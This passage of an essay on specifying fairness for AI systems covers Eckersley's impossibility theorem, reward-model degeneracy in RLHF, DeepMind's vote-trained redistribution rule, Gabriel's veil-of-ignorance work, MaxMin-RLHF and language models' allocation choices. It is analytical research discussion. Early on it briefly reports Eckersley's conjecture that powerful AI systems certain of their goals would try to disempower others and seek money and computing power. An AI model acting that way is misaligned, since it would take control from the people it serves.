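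If the system multiplies each objective's score by that objective's probability and adds the results, it has a single fixed ranking again, and the theorem applies to it in full. Uncertainty helps only if the system sometimes holds back or asks. But if C is ill and the system waits for an answer, C may die even though every objective on its list would have supported treatment. Eckersley accepts that none of the available responses is ideal, and that even an uncertain system will sometimes violate one of the conditions, at least by inaction.

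He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful systems with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of goals. The second conjecture looks doubtful, since a system unsure of its goals might still want money and computing power, which help with nearly any goal.

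### Giving up a condition

The best reply to Eckersley is that one of the four conditions may be false. The theorem proves that they can't all be true, but it doesn't settle whether a correct ranking exists. Physicists who find that four attractive assumptions contradict each other usually try to work out which one is false.

Quality is the most likely condition to drop. Eckersley cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued in 2008 that the Repugnant Conclusion is acceptable despite seeming undesirable. One reason to agree is that Quality requires comparing a thousand people with a population of any size, and nobody can picture a trillion lives well enough to trust their reaction. The other three conditions rest on comparisons that are easier to grasp. Someone who drops Quality can keep those three and maximise total wellbeing in good conscience, provided they accept what happens to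 the thousand people at 100.

Eckersley doesn't say that this is wrong, but argues that, with so much uncertainty and no political agreement about which condition to drop, it would currently be irresponsible to build one choice into a powerful system. That is a claim about what to deploy, and a person can accept it while remaining fairly sure that Huemer is right. The claim gets stronger as the system's reach grows, because creating a population of ten billion people at 0.01 would be much harder to reverse than an error in a philosophy paper.

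Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and knowledge, and notes that researchers have proved impossibility results for fairness in classifiers. But this cycle depends on adding the million newcomers. If the same three people exist whatever the optimiser does, Dominance Addition does not apply, and a prioritarian sum satisfies Egalitarian Dominance while still favouring the worse-off. A designer can then state fairness and abundance in one formula without contradiction. That formula is no longer enough when the goal also includes "life" and the optimiser can affect who is born.

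## Learning distributive goals from people

A designer who can't write a formula for fairness might hope that a capable system will instead learn from examples what people mean by the word. The system would then also learn that hardly anyone who asks for equality wants Levelled.

A capable system may well learn that and still choose Levelled if its objective is only to reduce the gap. Learning the objective itself from people is more promising, but its success depends on what the training puts into that objective.

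### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. Developers first train a model on good examples of the task. They then ask people, called raters, to choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and use the choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

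The second step usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Suppose raters compare only the Status quo and Transfer, and three-quarters prefer Transfer. The reward for Transfer must then be higher by about 1.1, but the choices don't show why raters prefer it. Transfer cuts the largest gap from 8 to 2 and raises C from 2 to 5. A reward model based only on the gap fits the data perfectly if each point of the gap lowers the reward by 0.18. A reward model based only on the lowest level fits just as well if each point raises the reward by 0.37. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell use the term degeneracy for this problem, in which many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

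The first reward model predicts that 59 per cent of raters would prefer Levelled to Transfer, and the second predicts 25 per cent. The third step of training can then turn a mild error into a near-certain choice. If the penalty for changing behaviour has weight *β*, the best policy chooses each option in proportion to its original probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*β*). With *β* = 0.1 and options that were equally likely at first, a system trained on the gap would choose Levelled about 39 times for every time it chose Transfer.

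Asking raters to compare Levelled with Transfer would expose the mistake. This is an advantage over writing a formula, because raters only have to recognise a bad outcome when they see one. But it works only if someone thinks to show them the outcome and they reject it.

### People who throw things away

In 2007 the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published a questionnaire study in which people divided goods between others as fairly as they could. Respondents couldn't split a good, but they could throw it away. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reproduces the answers.

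One problem had two recipients and three goods. The first recipient valued the goods at 49, 46 and 5, and the second at 47, 48 and 5. Most respondents (70.4 per cent) gave each recipient their favourite good and threw the third away, which left the recipients with 49 and 48. Only 23.2 per cent gave the third good to the second recipient, which raised the second recipient's total to 53 and did not lower the first's.

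Envy is a partial explanation. If the second recipient got the spare good, their bundle would be worth 51 to the first recipient, whose own is worth only 49. If the first recipient got it, the second would envy the first. Throwing it away means that neither prefers the other's share, and it wastes only five points.

Envy doesn't explain why people chose equality in another problem, with three recipients and four goods. 32.6 per cent of respondents chose (45, 45, 45), while 28.1 per cent chose (48, 60, 52). The second division is better for everyone, and no recipient would want to swap goods with another. Exact equality gives the recipients 25 fewer points in total, but some of the people who chose it may not have found the better division, since they had to work out the possibilities themselves.

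A reward model trained on such answers could learn to level down even if it captured everyone's preferences correctly. More data from the same people would only make it more confident. Applying what it learned to decisions with higher stakes is also risky, because someone who throws away a trinket worth five points to avoid a quarrel hasn't agreed to close a hospital for the same reason.

### A redistribution rule trained on votes

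People may choose differently when their own money is at stake. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system at DeepMind to find a redistribution rule that players would vote for.

Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players could keep their coins or pay some into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. After playing ten rounds under each of two rules, they voted for the one they wanted to use again.

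The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. A learning system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people tested the result, and their data improved the simulation for another round of training. The table shows how players behaved under three standard rules in an earlier experiment, and how the learned rule later did against each of them:

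| Standard rule | How it divides the fund | Effect on contributions | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | Fell over time | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins paid in | Rose over time | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of a player's coins paid in | Rose for the poorer players, flat for the richest | 54.5% |

Equal shares did badly because a player got back only 0.4 of each coin they paid in. Each player therefore did better by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others paid in.

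The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, so a poor player who contributed both of their 2 coins did well. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. Its narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal groups, where it got 47.4 per cent of the vote, too close to half to show a preference either way. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for about an hour to do the same job and paid them £2 per vote, and 63.3 per cent of a new set of players preferred the learned rule to the trained people.

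As with taxes in the AI Economist, a redistribution rule could shrink the total by discouraging the richest player. This happened when the researchers trained a second system to win votes from simulated players who maximised only their own earnings. In unequal groups, this system paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. Real people in the richest position quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2 per cent of players preferred the original rule. Both systems had the same objective, so the harm came from a mistaken model of how people respond.

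Using votes as the objective gives some protection against levelling down. If A, B and C vote according to their own wellbeing, Levelled can't beat the Status quo, because A and B lose and C gains nothing. But voting doesn't protect C. An outcome of (9, 9, 0) would beat Transfer by two votes to one, although both have a total of 18. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and suggest adding terms to the objective that protect minorities. Somebody would have to write those terms, which brings back part of the problem learning was supposed to solve.

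Majority votes may not produce a winner. With 18 points to divide among three people, (9, 9, 0) loses to (10, 0, 8), which loses to (0, 8, 10), which loses to (9, 9, 0). A system that kept looking for a more popular option would never settle on one.

### Fair ways of choosing a principle

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that AI developers should look for principles that people who disagree about morality can all accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everybody else, because reasonable people hold different moral views and evidence doesn't settle all their disagreements. Building that theory into a powerful system would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

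He doesn't think learning from behaviour avoids this task. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour the system should copy, and behaviour can be a poor guide to what people are owed. Some preferences are malicious, and others reflect deprivation. He takes the point about deprivation from Amartya Sen: people who have had little for a long time may stop hoping for more. A system that learned from C's requests might treat C as content with 2.

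Gabriel discusses three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, such as basic human rights. Another is to combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure. The third is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs.

Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody. That would exclude Levelled when the Status quo is available. He suggests more tentatively that they would also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and would favour egalitarian or prioritarian principles.

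Gabriel then joined a DeepMind team that tested the veil of ignorance on real people. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked participants to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game where some players had much better fields than others. The assistant would either mostly help in the best fields, which increased the group's total harvest, or help the disadvantaged players.

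Participants who didn't know which field they would get were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged than participants who did know. They were also more likely to keep to their choice later, when they knew how the assistant would affect them and had a selfish reason to switch. The results held whether participants read a description of the game or played it. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the veil of ignorance as a tool for making fair decisions about AI when people don't agree on a single set of values.

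The assistant in this game could only add to someone's harvest, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would choose to level down. Still, asking people for a principle has an advantage over learning from their choices between outcomes. Helping the worst-off player also narrows the gap between players, so the assistant's actions could fit either the aim of helping that player or the aim of equality. The principle "help the disadvantaged" is clearer, because it gives no reason to damage the best fields.

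In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers called their study "only a part of the puzzle" and noted that it covered one harvesting scenario. They wanted the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures.

Some people will also reject the veil as a test. A person who believes that those who work harder deserve more may see no reason to ignore who worked harder. Treating everyone's position as equally irrelevant is itself a view about justice. Many people find that view attractive, but a developer who uses the veil has already taken a side in some of the disagreements that Gabriel wants to handle fairly.

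### Averaging the raters

A developer who has collected thousands of judgements still has to combine them. Standard training does so without anyone making an explicit decision. If *p_u* is the probability that a rater from group *u* prefers answer 1, and *η_u* is that group's share of the data, a single reward model tries to match the average

$$p=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u$$

Suppose 80 per cent of the data come from people who prefer the longer of two answers nine times out of ten, and 20 per cent from people who prefer it one time in ten. Overall, the longer answer is preferred 74 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores longer answers higher and the second group rarely gets what it wants.

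Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward must fit a group badly if its preferences are distinctive enough, and that their lower bound on the error rises as the group's share of the data falls. They also measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted the choices of two groups, as they varied the number of raters from each:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
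|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With only twice as many raters in the majority, the model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group. The software doesn't need to know the groups in advance. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. It then applies maximin to the groups. If *r_u* is the reward for group *u*, the language model's policy *π* has to maximise

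$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where *D* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point *π*₀. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to please that group more.

The experiments used models that were small for their time. In one experiment, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. With a single reward, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With the maximin objective, its reviews were positive and short.

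In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 stood in for the raters and also judged the results. On one of three datasets, the maximin model beat the original model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons for the first group and 60 per cent for the second. The figures for a single-reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. Results on the other two datasets were similar, with a large gain for the minority and no loss to the majority. In some other mixtures, the single-reward model did very slightly better for the majority, but a difference of a point or so means little with only 50 test prompts. There was no obvious levelling down, presumably because a single answer could often please both groups.

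Simulated raters with two clearly different tastes are much easier to sort than real people. Later work looked for methods that need less computation. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF and an approach based on weighted sums both have notable practical limitations, and proposes mixing different preferences in a separate step after training.

A more basic difficulty is that comparisons within a group don't show which group is worse off. If we add 3 to every reward for one group, the predicted choices stay the same, because they depend only on differences between rewards. But if that group's expected reward was 1 and the other group's was 2, it is now 4, so the algorithm would prioritise the other group instead. More comparisons within each group can't solve this, so someone has to set a common zero.

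Also, the least satisfied raters may be the people who object most strongly to what others have, rather than those with the hardest lives. If one group of raters wants Levelled and another wants Growth, maximin over their satisfaction gives the first group much more influence than its size would.

Any method of combining judgements distributes influence between people. Suppose two groups of raters score Growth and Transfer out of ten, on a scale that we can compare:

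| Option | First group | Second group | Average at 70:30 | Average at 50:50 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Transfer | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7 | 5 |

If 70 per cent of raters belong to the first group, averaging selects Growth. Maximin selects Transfer, and so does averaging if the company recruits equal numbers from each group. The developer can therefore decide how much C gets just by hiring different raters.

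People could vote on how to combine their judgements, but they would first need a rule for counting those votes, and Gabriel recognises that this risks an endless regress. Theorems building on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work also show that every consistent way of turning individual rankings into a collective one violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel still thinks people can compare the available proposals through a public process that gives the chosen one legitimacy. That seems better than leaving the choice to whoever set up the training data, though it doesn't guarantee a good principle. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past widely accepted serious injustices.

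### How language models divide goods

Hosseini and Khanna gave Herreiner and Puppe's problems to four language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division.

Like the human respondents, all four models threw away the spare good in the problem with two recipients. Across all ten problems, however, each model chose the most equal division in only 6.5 to 8.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 30.7 per cent for people. When the choice was between (45, 45, 45) and (48, 60, 52), GPT-4o proposed exact equality once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

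The researchers then gave the models a list of possible divisions and asked them to pick the fairest. This time GPT-4o and Claude chose (45, 45, 45) more than 80 per cent of the time, even though (48, 60, 52) was on the same list. They did the same in a problem where the alternatives included (52, 48, 51). In both cases they rejected a division that was better for all three people, so some language models have discarded value to achieve equality. Gemini and Llama almost never chose exact equality from a list. Gemini usually chose the highest total instead, which in the first problem was (48, 20, 97).

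The first experiment does not show that the models cared about waste. In one problem, giving all five units of money to one person would bring everyone to 45 without throwing anything away. More than half of the human respondents found this solution, but GPT-4o found it in 8 per cent of attempts, Gemini in 2 per cent, and the other two models never did. The models' explanations suggest that they handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which seldom produces equality, and they often made errors of logic. Working out an equal division is also much harder than spotting three identical numbers in a list.

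The models' choices also changed with details irrelevant to fairness. In one problem, when the prompt required a fixed answer format, Gemini gave the same division 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers reordered the goods. When they asked for "an allocation" instead of a fair one, all the models tended to maximise the total. Instructions didn't reliably fix this. When told that it cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced exact equality in only about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other models did so less often.

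Newer models may be better at finding good divisions and may also have different preferences. A useful test would give a model the same problem with and without a list of options, and include an equal division that is worse for everyone. Repeating the test with medical care instead of household goods would show whether the model still gives up 25 points to make the three scores equal when the stakes are higher.
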